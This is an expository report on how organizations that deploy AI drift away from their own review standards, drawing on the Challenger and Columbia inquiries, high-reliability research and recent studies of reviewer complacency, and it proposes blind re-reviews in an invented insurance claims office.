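# Countermeasures against drift in organizations that deploy AI systems

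## How organizations that use AI drift, and what a countermeasure has to do

Organizational drift occurs when an organization's practice moves away from the standard it set itself, in small steps that each seem reasonable. Organizations often put safeguards in place when they first adopt an AI system. An insurer might let a system draft claim decisions on condition that an employee reads every draft, or let it settle small claims alone for a three-month trial. A year later, the employee reads the long drafts but skims the rest, and the trial has never ended. This happens in large part because nothing has gone wrong in the meantime.

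The insurer is a deployer, an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, as opposed to the developer that builds it. Deployers can choose among many practices meant to stop drift, such as planted errors and expiry dates for permissions. Most of the evidence on these practices comes from older fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Whether a practice will work depends on what makes organizations drift, and three accounts from the study of accidents supply much of the vocabulary for describing those causes.

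### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, and its seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber O-rings failed to hold back hot gas from the burning fuel. Neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected the gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened where the design analysis had predicted it would close. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Management at neither organization called for a redesign or for grounding the shuttle. The commission found that as the damage recurred, they raised the amount they considered acceptable.

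The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a standard comes to count as normal because no harm has followed. Her explanation does not depend on reckless managers. In *System Effects*, she describes engineers who faced ambiguous signals. After a flight with a burned ring, later flights would show less damage or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents fell outside anything the engineers had accepted before, and they dismissed these as too unusual to repeat. When damage did repeat often enough, they began to see it as evidence that the machine was running as predicted.

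For example, a shuttle launched in January 1985 after three nights of unprecedented cold on the pad, and engineers later found that gas had burned past the primary O-ring and reached the backup. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), they realized they needed data on cold and erosion, but they thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida, and the tests were delayed. On the eve of the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, they had no test results to show.

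The Board likened NASA's engineering experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. Reviewers compared new damage with damage that earlier reviews had accepted, when they should have compared it with the original design. Each step therefore looked small, and the standard shifted with the practice. Following procedure did not prevent this. According to Vaughan, NASA's staff believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules, so an auditor who checked only whether they had followed the rules would have found little to object to.

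The Board, which was investigating the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, found the same history in NASA's treatment of insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank and struck the vehicle. The parallel is close, but it provides less independent confirmation than it seems to, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that draws it, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes.

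### Why practice moves in one direction

Vaughan explains how people come to accept a departure, but says less about why departures so regularly favour speed and economy. The usual source for that is the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, a workload that staff find unacceptable, and errors and accidents. People vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the Brownian motion of gas molecules, and so discover which methods take less effort. Management steadily pushes for lower costs. Together, these pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third, where accidents happen.

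Layers of protection can hide drift, because a lapse in one safeguard has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen concludes that such defences are likely to degenerate systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. For example, an insurer may have a human reviewer, a monthly audit and an appeals process. The reviewer can relax because the auditors will look, and the auditors can take smaller samples because claimants may appeal.

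Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies. A safety campaign counters the pressure to reduce cost and effort, but only while it continues. A wider safety margin tends to disappear as people adapt to it. He would rather identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people at work, and let them learn to cope near it. He supports this conceptual model with accident investigations and field studies. It describes the direction of drift but not its speed, and a manager could not use it to measure how far an office has already drifted.

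The third account is Scott Snook's study of a military accident. On April 14, 1994, US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people (GAO, *Operation Provide Comfort*, 1997). Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, proposed the term "practical drift" for what his publisher summarizes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He concluded, disturbingly, that the people involved had behaved much as one would expect.

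Local convenience is enough to cause practical drift, even when nobody has explained away an alarming test result. The harm can then fall on a party that still relies on the written procedure. For example, an insurer's audit department may still size its own checks on the manual's claim that a reviewer reads every draft, long after reviewers have stopped doing so.

### From developers to deployers

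Writers on AI have begun to use this literature. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from it and illustrates them with the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Production pressure gives people a reason to reduce the friction that safety work causes, until those who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous. Past success creates false assurance when people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Independent oversight weakens when overseers and the people they oversee grow comfortable with each other. On the 737 MAX, for example, Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally supervised.

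Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is, even though no one is hiding it. The sources on Challenger disagree about what senior people knew, and this affects the choice of remedy. The Presidential Commission found that those who decided to launch did not know the recent history of O-ring trouble. Vaughan holds that everyone at NASA knew of the problem, and that the engineers told their superiors the risk was acceptable. More reporting would fix the problem the Commission describes, but it would do little about the one Vaughan describes, because senior people already received the reports and had no means of testing the engineers' judgement.

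Barkett and colleagues write about the companies that build frontier models, and they acknowledge that their contribution is conceptual. They chose their cases for the quality of the records, and all of the cases ended in disaster, so the cases show how drift operates but not how often it ends badly. However, they also cite a systematic review of thirty-three studies, in industries from rail to healthcare, which found these dynamics in every sector it covered. They concede that the public evidence on AI companies also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they suggest a useful test that deployers can also apply. Learning should follow new safety information, whereas normalization should follow competitive events. For example, an insurer that halved its review time could check whether it did so after a measurement or after a backlog.

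The mechanisms take other forms in an organization that deploys AI. Pressure comes from caseloads and from the savings that justified buying the system. If the business case assumed that each reviewer would handle twice as many files, the plan already required them to read faster. A shortage of complaints creates false assurance. Oversight is weak from the start if the manager who championed the purchase also supervises the people who check the system, as may happen.

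Structural secrecy changes most, because the model now comes from a separate organization under contract. A deployer normally cannot inspect the model and may not hear about an update that changes its errors. The deployer's past experience would then describe a system it no longer uses. Often it also lacks a baseline, a level of performance or care fixed at a stated time, against which to compare later practice. If nobody measured how often staff made mistakes before the AI was introduced, the organization cannot tell whether the AI and a reviewer together do better or worse. These points are inferences from the deployer's position and do not show how common each gap is.

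*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, finds that controls move progressively further out of the deploying organization's hands when AI agents from different organizations deal with each other. It also observes that errors in software surface quickly, while in a field such as law a qualified person has to assess the output. Claims decisions are closer to law, because a wrongly refused claim looks like any other refusal until someone competent reopens the file.

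Some drift happens without any lapse in checking. In *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, Bate and Lloyd (2026) describe a manager who uses generative AI to write performance feedback and so avoids a hard conversation. The tone improves, but it becomes harder to tell whose judgement the feedback reflects. They call this value drift and stress that it can occur without an ethical breach. The article is an opinion piece with illustrations but no measurements. Still, it identifies a change that a compliance check would miss, because the written values stay the same while their meaning in daily use shifts.

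The deployer can still change the human side, because it holds the case files, employs the reviewers and decides how they spend their time. The countermeasures therefore focus there.

### A reviewer who is usually right to agree

The example used here is an invented claims office, whose figures stay the same throughout. Each month an AI system drafts 10,000 decisions for the office, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. The reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that they detect and correct, is 80% at launch, so they correct 160 of the 200 and the other 40 reach claimants.

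| Catch rate | Wrong drafts | Errors corrected | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (launch) | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |

The reviewers in this office see 49 sound drafts for every faulty one, which can lead to automation complacency, where people check an automated system less because it is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people are doing several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. According to a summary of the paper, it affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training does not remove it. The review predates today's language models, so applying it to people who read AI-drafted letters is an inference, but the conditions match. A claims reviewer has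 a queue to clear, calls to answer and a target to meet, and careful reading usually finds nothing to correct.

If that is right, hiring experienced reviewers and sending them on a course will not hold the catch rate at 80%.

### How little a clean record proves

The natural reply is that an office would notice. Probability gives some reason for doubt. Suppose each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is then

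(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The highest failure rate consistent with a clean run at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this expression equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so this rate is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean cases it gives 1%. Since 0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.05, a system that fails in 1% of cases would get through 300 cases without a failure about one time in twenty. An organization would need about 30,000 clean cases to bring the upper limit down to one failure in 10,000.

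NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a vehicle before the Challenger disaster. If those missions are treated as independent trials, 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

If a manager at the claims office audits 300 decisions drawn at random from the month's reviewed output, and 40 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, the audit has about a 30% chance of finding no errors. If the catch rate falls to 60%, twice as many errors escape review, and the same audit still has about a 9% chance of finding none. Both figures hold only if the auditor recognizes every error in the sample. The manager can't tell from the reviewers' log whether review has gotten worse either. The log shows the override rate, which is the share of all AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, and that rate can fall because the model has improved or because reviewers are reading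 less carefully.

Real records are usually weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Errors in AI drafts are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads a policy clause will misread it the same way in every file that contains it, so 300 similar files may amount to only a handful of separate tests. The count may also have to restart from zero when the model is updated. Finally, failures become known only if someone looks for them, so an office that checks less will tend to have a cleaner record.

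### Four questions to ask of any countermeasure

The following four questions are this report's own, based on the accounts above. A practice that fails any of them has a specific weakness, but passing all four doesn't rule out excessive cost or poor design.

- **Does it yield information that ordinary work does not?** The claims office issues 10,000 decisions a month whether its reviewers catch 80% of the errors or 60%, and the two months can look alike from the manager's desk. A useful practice produces a different result in each.

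- **Is its standard fixed outside current practice?** NASA compared new damage with damage it had already accepted. An office that compares this month's reviewing with last month's can lose half its catch rate over two years without one monthly fall large enough to report.

- **Must someone with power act on the result?** In January 1978 John Miller, a branch chief at NASA's Marshall center, signed a memo warning that a poor seal at the booster joint could lead to catastrophic failure. A year later, having had no response, he signed another. The Presidential Commission found no reply to him. The warning was accurate and eight years early, and its recipient was free to leave it unanswered.

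- **Does it still work when attention fades?** NASA made extensive reforms after Challenger, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that management had since undone many of them under pressure to economize. A reminder to read carefully depends on the same attention whose decline it is supposed to prevent. A permission that lapses on a set date takes effect even if everyone has forgotten it.

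## What high-reliability organizations can and cannot prove

Some organizations seem to run dangerous operations for decades without drifting into disaster. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations because they have far fewer serious accidents than their hazards would suggest. Much of the advice on preventing drift draws on them. The reasoning is that these organizations are safe and follow certain practices, so the practices must keep them safe. If so, a deployer can copy the practices and expect a similar result.

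### Carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant

The idea of the high-reliability organization comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began a research project in the mid-1980s. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that earlier studies of organizations doing hazardous technical work had generally concluded that most would fail spectacularly at some point. The Berkeley group studied organizations that could easily have failed but had not: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Rochlin and colleagues considered flight operations at sea the most extreme case, with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency.

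The project relied on intensive case studies. Roberts explains in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little value, because they work only if the researcher already knows the basics of what is going on. On the carriers, for instance, the group found a "buddy system" in which one crew member watches what another does.

Karl Weick, who joined the project early, later reviewed the case studies with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld and drew five principles from them. Weick and Sutcliffe popularized these principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The table pairs each principle with a practice from either the carriers or the hospital programmes that the Evidence Synthesis Program of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reviewed in 2019. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught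 it or because it happened to have no effect.

| Principle | What it asks of staff | One practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a near miss as a chance to improve, and never as proof of success | Hospital staff routinely share the errors they caught in time |
| Reluctance to simplify | Accept that work is complex and can fail in new ways | Investigators look for the root causes of an event and log them in a tracking system |
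| Sensitivity to operations | Stay aware of the current state of the work | Departments raise problems at a short daily safety briefing |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare for failures that are unlikely but possible | Teams rehearse emergencies in simulations |
| Deference to expertise | Give weight to whoever knows most, whatever their rank | The lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing |

The five principles describe ways of thinking, and a company can endorse them all without changing what it does. Only the practices in the right-hand column are specific enough to test.

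### From a good record to a cause

Roberts once proposed judging an organization's safety by counting the times it could have failed catastrophically but did not. An organization qualified as highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. This is a strong test for operations as frequent as aircraft landings.

The record proves much less about rarer disasters. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) praises the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which exists to keep submarines from flooding. In 45 years the program had no loss involving a failure of hull integrity. If each year counts as one trial, the yearly chance of such a loss could still be as high as about 6%. Counting each submarine separately would lower that limit, but submarines that share designs and maintenance rules are not independent trials.

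Leveson and colleagues also object that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but reliable parts can still combine to cause an accident. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every component worked as specified. Its landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software, as designed, treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Something similar could happen in the claims office. Suppose one team shortens claimants' files before the AI system reads them, and reviewers check each draft against the shortened file. Everyone could follow instructions and the office could still refuse valid claims because the deciding document was missing from the shortened file.

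The next step, inferring the cause of a good record, is weaker because researchers chose the organizations for their records, which statisticians call selecting on the dependent variable. Suppose 80 of 100 plants hold a daily safety briefing, and the briefings have no effect. Ten plants have a serious accident, eight with briefings and two without. A researcher who visits only the 90 safe plants will find briefings at 72 of them, or 80%, and may well conclude that briefings keep plants safe. The researcher would have to visit the other ten to discover that 80% of those hold briefings too. Roberts concedes that most high-reliability research still selects its cases in this way.

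An organization can also lose the high-reliability label after an accident. After the US submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001, an Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation newsletter article (APSF, 2003) described the submarine crew's culture as having gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If organizations lose the label as soon as they have an accident, then high-reliability organizations will have good records by definition.

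Some of the practices that researchers observe may have no effect on reliability. The Berkeley group knew little of the organizations' histories, and Roberts thinks it probably failed to recognize procedures that had outlived their purpose. She retells a story, which she calls apocryphal, about an army gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that he was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had.

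Finally, other conditions that accompanied the practices could explain the safety record. US law has required certified aircraft and licensed pilots since 1926. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues credit this design for much of the system's safety. They add that the organizations in the original studies understood their technology almost completely, changed it slowly, and either existed to provide safety or could easily put it first. The researchers observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences. The case studies therefore cannot separate the effect of the five principles from the effect of these other conditions, though this does not show that the principles are useless.

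### Perrow, Sagan and the problem of near misses

While the Berkeley group was explaining how organizations avoid disaster, the sociologist Charles Perrow was arguing that some cannot avoid it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he identified two properties of technical systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a local failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties, however good the management.

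He did not expect backups to solve the problem, because each one adds complexity and can encourage people to take risks. Leveson and colleagues give the Challenger launch as an example. The backup O-ring reassured managers about launching in the cold, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. An insurer could make the same mistake by adding a second reviewer who works from the same AI summary of the file as the first, because both would miss any fact the summary left out.

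The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near accidents with nuclear weapons, and writers usually place him on Perrow's side. High-reliability researchers reply that organizations with such serious hazards and so few accidents must be doing something right. Some of them now prefer the term "reliability-seeking" and judge an organization by how it manages its hazards, regardless of its accident rate. Under this standard, a single accident doesn't refute the theory, but the theory is also harder to refute with other evidence.

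Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's cases fit both accounts. A bomb that falls without detonating may show that everyone was lucky or that the safeguards worked. The claims office's own records are ambiguous in the same way. Reviewers correct 160 drafts each month, which one manager could take as proof that review works and another as proof that the AI system makes too many mistakes.

The same critics fault both theories. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, although both have good safety records. He placed mining relatively low, although it has historically been very dangerous. He admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents. The high-reliability researchers claimed to have found complex, tightly coupled systems that were safe, but engineers had deliberately made one of their examples,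 air traffic control, loosely coupled.

Leveson and her co-authors prefer to treat safety as a control problem. Whoever controls a process needs an accurate picture of its current state, and accidents often follow when that picture is wrong. They describe a health minister who receives no reports of bad water and so believes the water is better than it is. A manager who receives no reports of wrong claims decisions is in much the same position. Their evidence comes mainly from applying their own modelling method to organizations such as NASA. This shows that analysts can use the method, but not that organizations using it have fewer accidents.

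### Hospitals that adopted the principles on purpose

Hospitals offer a better test because many of them adopted the principles on a known date, so researchers can compare results before and after. The VA Evidence Synthesis Program searched for studies published between January 2010 and January 2019 and found seven that measured effects, mostly in children's hospitals. The four most comprehensive programmes reported large falls in serious safety events, in which a departure from good practice seriously harms a patient.

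| Programme | Time since start | Fall in serious safety events |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Children's Hospital Association | 2 years | 55% |
| Nationwide Children's Hospital | 2 years | 83% |
| Cincinnati Children's Hospital | 4 years | 67% |
| Genesis Health System | 9 years | 100% |

A fifth programme, at Johns Hopkins, reported 79% fewer potentially preventable harms. These results are impressive, and at some hospitals they lasted for years, so one lucky year is unlikely to explain them. However, none of the seven studies compared its hospitals with others over the same period. Several hospitals were introducing electronic medical records at around the same time, which could also have prevented errors. All four programmes in the table hired the same consulting firm. Many of the hospitals were already performing well, so the results may not carry over to weaker ones. The reviewers rated the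 overall strength of the evidence as low.

They also suggest a dose-response relationship, in which harm falls further the longer a programme runs. The figures in the table support this only weakly. Harm fell further at Nationwide in two years than at Cincinnati in four, and any steady improvement across health care would also produce bigger falls over longer periods.

Staff surveys in Cincinnati showed improvement in organizational learning and in feedback about errors, no change in whether staff expected punishment for mistakes, and a decline in openness of communication. The theory behind the programmes holds that safety improves because people speak up about small problems, so it does not easily explain a fall in harm alongside less openness. Less openness could also lower the count of events, if staff report fewer of them. The review does not show that this happened, but a hospital can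 rule it out only if it finds harm by some means other than staff reports.

The programmes were also expensive. Between 2007 and 2012, Nationwide expanded its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 and its quality-improvement budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. Adding that many staff might reduce harm under almost any set of principles. An insurer that adopts high-reliability vocabulary without adding staff has no reason to expect the same results.

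Later work has not changed these conclusions much. *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice* (Veazie, Peterson and Bourne, 2022), the journal version of the VA review, again found better outcomes but a low level of evidence, and called for studies with control groups. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), which covers a three-year pilot at a single VA hospital, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what adopting the principles directly achieves.

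The reviewers suggested that the VA's expansion could supply the missing comparison, with hospitals waiting their turn serving as a control group for those that went first. But the VA chose its 18 lead sites partly for their better safety performance, so the two groups would have differed from the start. Some of the progress measures the VA has since used count activity. According to *The Role of High Reliability Organization Foundational Practices*, coaches at 27 sites observed a 27% increase in leader rounding, in which managers visit the wards to talk with staff. More visits may well help, but their number doesn't show whether fewer patients came to harm.

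### Thirty-three papers on normalization of deviance

The evidence that organizations drift has a similar weakness. Barkett and colleagues cite the systematic review *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), which includes 33 papers from a search of four databases. Fourteen concern health care, and the rest cover industries such as oil, rail, aviation and firefighting.

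They derived seven components of the process from these papers. Four are organizational: production pressure, leadership, culture, and the design of procedures and workplaces. The other three are growing tolerance of risk, a lack of negative consequences, and the quality of the response to early warnings. In one example, clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully emerged from anaesthesia, to free the operating room sooner. Usually the patient is unharmed, and the shortcut becomes routine.

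The review by Sedlar and colleagues lists useful things to look for, but it cannot show how common drift is. They included only papers that discussed normalization of deviance or of risk, so they were bound to find it in every sector they covered. Most of the literature is conceptual or consists of case studies, and they did not use a formal tool to grade its quality. They also left out finance, retail and project management, reasoning that people's motives for cutting corners probably differ where there is no obvious physical danger. An insurer's claims office would be excluded for the same reason.

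Researchers who mapped the anomalies reported on space shuttle missions found that the number fell before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters, probably because staff no longer thought some anomalies were worth reporting. A fall in reported problems can therefore be a symptom of drift.

They also describe how a new safeguard can encourage shortcuts, because people treat it as a solution to a known problem when it was only meant as a backup. Countermeasures against drift can have the same effect.

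### From a flight deck to a claims office

Even if the five principles do keep carriers safe, they may not work in an office that uses AI, where failures can be harder to see. Everyone on a flight deck sees a bad landing within seconds. One of Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organization is that people notice and criticize any decline in safety or service almost immediately. The claims office may learn of a wrong refusal only months later, if the claimant appeals. Its staff can't follow the principle of preoccupation with failure when they don't see the failures.

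The people who make the errors also don't suffer from them, unlike a careless deck crew, which endangers itself and its shipmates. When a reviewer is careless, the claimant goes without the money.

Deference to expertise may be harder to copy than it looks. Leveson and colleagues note that a junior seaman can stop a landing but cannot order one, and that stopping is almost always safe because the aircraft can go around. Holding back an insurance claim is not safe in the same way, since a claimant waiting for money to repair a roof suffers from the delay. An insurer that lets any reviewer stop a decision would also need a fast way to settle the stopped claims.

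The claims office risks complacency because it handles ten thousand drafts a month and nearly all of them are correct, but it also has enough drafts to run experiments that would be out of the question on an aircraft carrier. The VA reviewers considered randomized trials of whole hospital programmes impractical. A claims office could randomly assign each draft to one of two review methods. With about 100 wrong drafts in each group, a difference between catch rates of 80% and 60% would be about three times the standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. One month would be enough, provided that someone could establish independently which drafts were wrong.

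### Ranking the evidence

Few practices against drift have evidence of that quality, and the kinds of evidence differ greatly in what they can prove. On the question of whether a practice works, they rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Randomized trials in real work.** Chance decides which teams or cases receive the practice, so other differences tend to even out.
2. **Randomized laboratory experiments.** These isolate a cause well, but participants usually work briefly on an artificial task, while drift can take years.
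3. **Comparisons without random assignment.** One group adopts the practice while another carries on as before. The groups may have differed from the start.
4. **Before-and-after studies with no comparison group.** The hospital programmes belong here. Anything else that changed over the same period could explain the result.
5. **Case studies of organizations with good records.** The Berkeley studies show that a practice is workable and describe it closely, but they do not show that it caused the record.
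6. **Accident inquiries.** An inquiry can establish in detail how safeguards failed once, but it cannot show how often the same conduct ends without harm.

A review ranks no higher as evidence than the studies it collects. How closely a study matches the deployer's own work counts separately from the study's design, so an insurer may learn less from a randomized trial with airport baggage screeners than from a careful before-and-after study in another claims office.

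## Re-measuring human review against a fixed standard

Re-baselining means periodically measuring human review against a fixed standard that doesn't depend on current practice, and correcting any gap. The reviewers in the claims office caught 80% of the wrong drafts at launch. Re-baselining would show the manager what share they catch now, and would commit the office to act if that share had fallen too far.

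Re-measuring human review is meant to reveal declines that could otherwise go unnoticed. Qualified people decide the same claims afresh, without seeing the AI's answer, to find errors that the reviewers let through. Once managers know how many errors get through, they are then expected to bring the catch rate back up. Researchers have studied how review fails much more than whether measuring it leads anyone to repair it.

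Many organizations do something similar to re-baselining but don't measure the reviewers. Refresher training teaches reviewers what to look for, but attendance records don't show whether they catch more errors afterwards. Testing the model's accuracy measures the share of drafts that are wrong before review, so a model can pass even when the reviewers read nothing. Tracking the override rate is the most tempting substitute because the organization already has the data.

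### Why the override rate misleads

If reviewers never change a sound draft, the override rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate. At launch that is 2% × 80%, or 1.6%. If the rate later falls to 0.8%, the AI may be making half as many errors, or the reviewers may be catching half as large a share of them. The table gives monthly figures for both cases, based on 10,000 drafts.

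| What happened | Wrong drafts | Errors corrected | Sound drafts changed | Override rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 200 | 160 | 0 | 1.6% | 40 |
| The AI halves its errors | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.8% | 20 |
| The catch rate halves | 200 | 80 | 0 | 0.8% | 120 |
| The catch rate halves and reviewers change some sound drafts | 200 | 80 | 80 | 1.6% | 120 |

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers an organization that produces *V* outputs, each wrong with probability *p*, and whose reviewers detect an error with probability *d*. The reviewers find *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). The organization sees only the number of errors found, and it can't work out both *p* and *d* from that.

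The last row of the table shows that a steady override rate is no more reassuring than a falling one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that high correction rates don't necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal-detection task, in which a person has to pick out problems from imperfect cues. In any such task, people can catch more errors by objecting more often. A reviewer who rejected every draft would have a catch rate of 100%. The office therefore needs to know both the catch rate and the share of sound drafts that reviewers wrongly change.

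Re-measurements of human review should count corrections and ignore doubts that don't lead to a correction. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos and found that experts often disagreed with its faulty ratings but rarely revised their own.

### Review quality over time

Field data from software development have the same ambiguity. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, using 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and last tenth of each reviewer's work, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, the share of reviews in which reviewers requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and reviewers left 22% fewer comments on the code.

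Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains these figures. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same repositories over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The AI's changes had not become smaller. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

However, better code could also produce much of this pattern, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes would draw fewer comments and more approvals. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. This counts against the explanation, since an improved agent would improve for every reviewer at once. But experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, and the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. The researchers acknowledge that they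 had no direct measure of code quality. They could get one by asking qualified people to judge early and late samples of the code without knowing which was which.

An experiment that fixes the right answer in advance avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such an experiment on approval fatigue, the tendency of people who keep approving an AI agent's requests to stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, but that figure alone proves little because most requests are harmless. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

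Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it stood to benefit if human reviewers scored poorly. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own. Even so, better AI cannot explain why they caught the dangerous command less often as a session went on, because it was dangerous whenever it appeared. But the figures only show a decline within a session, and a claims office needs to know whether its reviewers get worse over a year.

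In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Nicolas Spatola (2026) draws a similar conclusion from his own experiments. He describes people who came to rely on an AI that gave them direct answers and then failed to detect even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether officials can spot failures after repeated exposure to a system. A test on the day they finish training would be too early to show the effect.

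### How an AI label affects expert judgement

Missed errors also have causes other than time. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10, and was randomly assigned to read that either a colleague or an AI system had given it. The work was also randomly assigned, and deserved either 8, which made the grade too harsh, or 2, which made it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

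When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed an AI had given it ended up an average of 1.59 points from the correct grade, compared with 1.39 for those who believed a human had, a raw difference of about 14%. The headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers and estimates the effect at 0.30 points. When the grade was too lenient, whether it was labeled as AI or human made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

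The remaining error is more worrying than the effect of the label. A teacher who left the harsh grade unchanged would have been 3 points off, and even with the human label, the average teacher was still off by nearly half that much. The task was also easy, since a checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect and the teachers had no deadline.

This design isolates the effect of the label, but Goulas and colleagues warn that the ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue of real grading could make deference stronger or weaker. Each teacher graded a single exercise, so the experiment can't show drift. Teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology seemed to defer most to the harsh AI grade, although the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their counterparts.

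A wrongly refused claim resembles a harsh grade because in both cases the AI was too strict. If claims reviewers behave as the teachers did, knowing that a draft came from an AI will make them worse at correcting wrongful refusals but have no clear effect on how well they correct wrongful payments. An office should therefore measure the two kinds of error separately.

### How to run a blind re-review

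Like the label experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) gives a reason to hide the AI's answer from the people who check the reviewers. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples in a simulated medical task, and some of them received suggestions from an AI that made systematic errors. Those participants made more errors than the ones who worked alone, although a warning about AI mistakes gave some protection. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants went on making a biased AI's errors after it had stopped advising them. A reviewer who has worked with a system for a year may therefore repeat its mistakes even when its answer is hidden.

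A claims office could proceed like this:

1. At launch, senior staff assemble a reference set of perhaps 200 past claims, agree on the right outcome for each and write down their reasons.
2. Every quarter, someone outside the review team draws a random sample of the AI's drafts, including those the reviewers approved and those they changed. The draw takes place after the reviewers have finished, so they can't take special care over the sampled files.
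3. Judges who don't normally use the AI decide each claim from the original file. They see neither the AI's draft and summary nor the reviewer's decision. Some claims from the reference set are in the pile, and the judges don't know which.
4. The office compares the AI's draft, the reviewer's final decision and the judge's decision. If the draft was wrong and the reviewer's decision was right, the reviewer caught the error.
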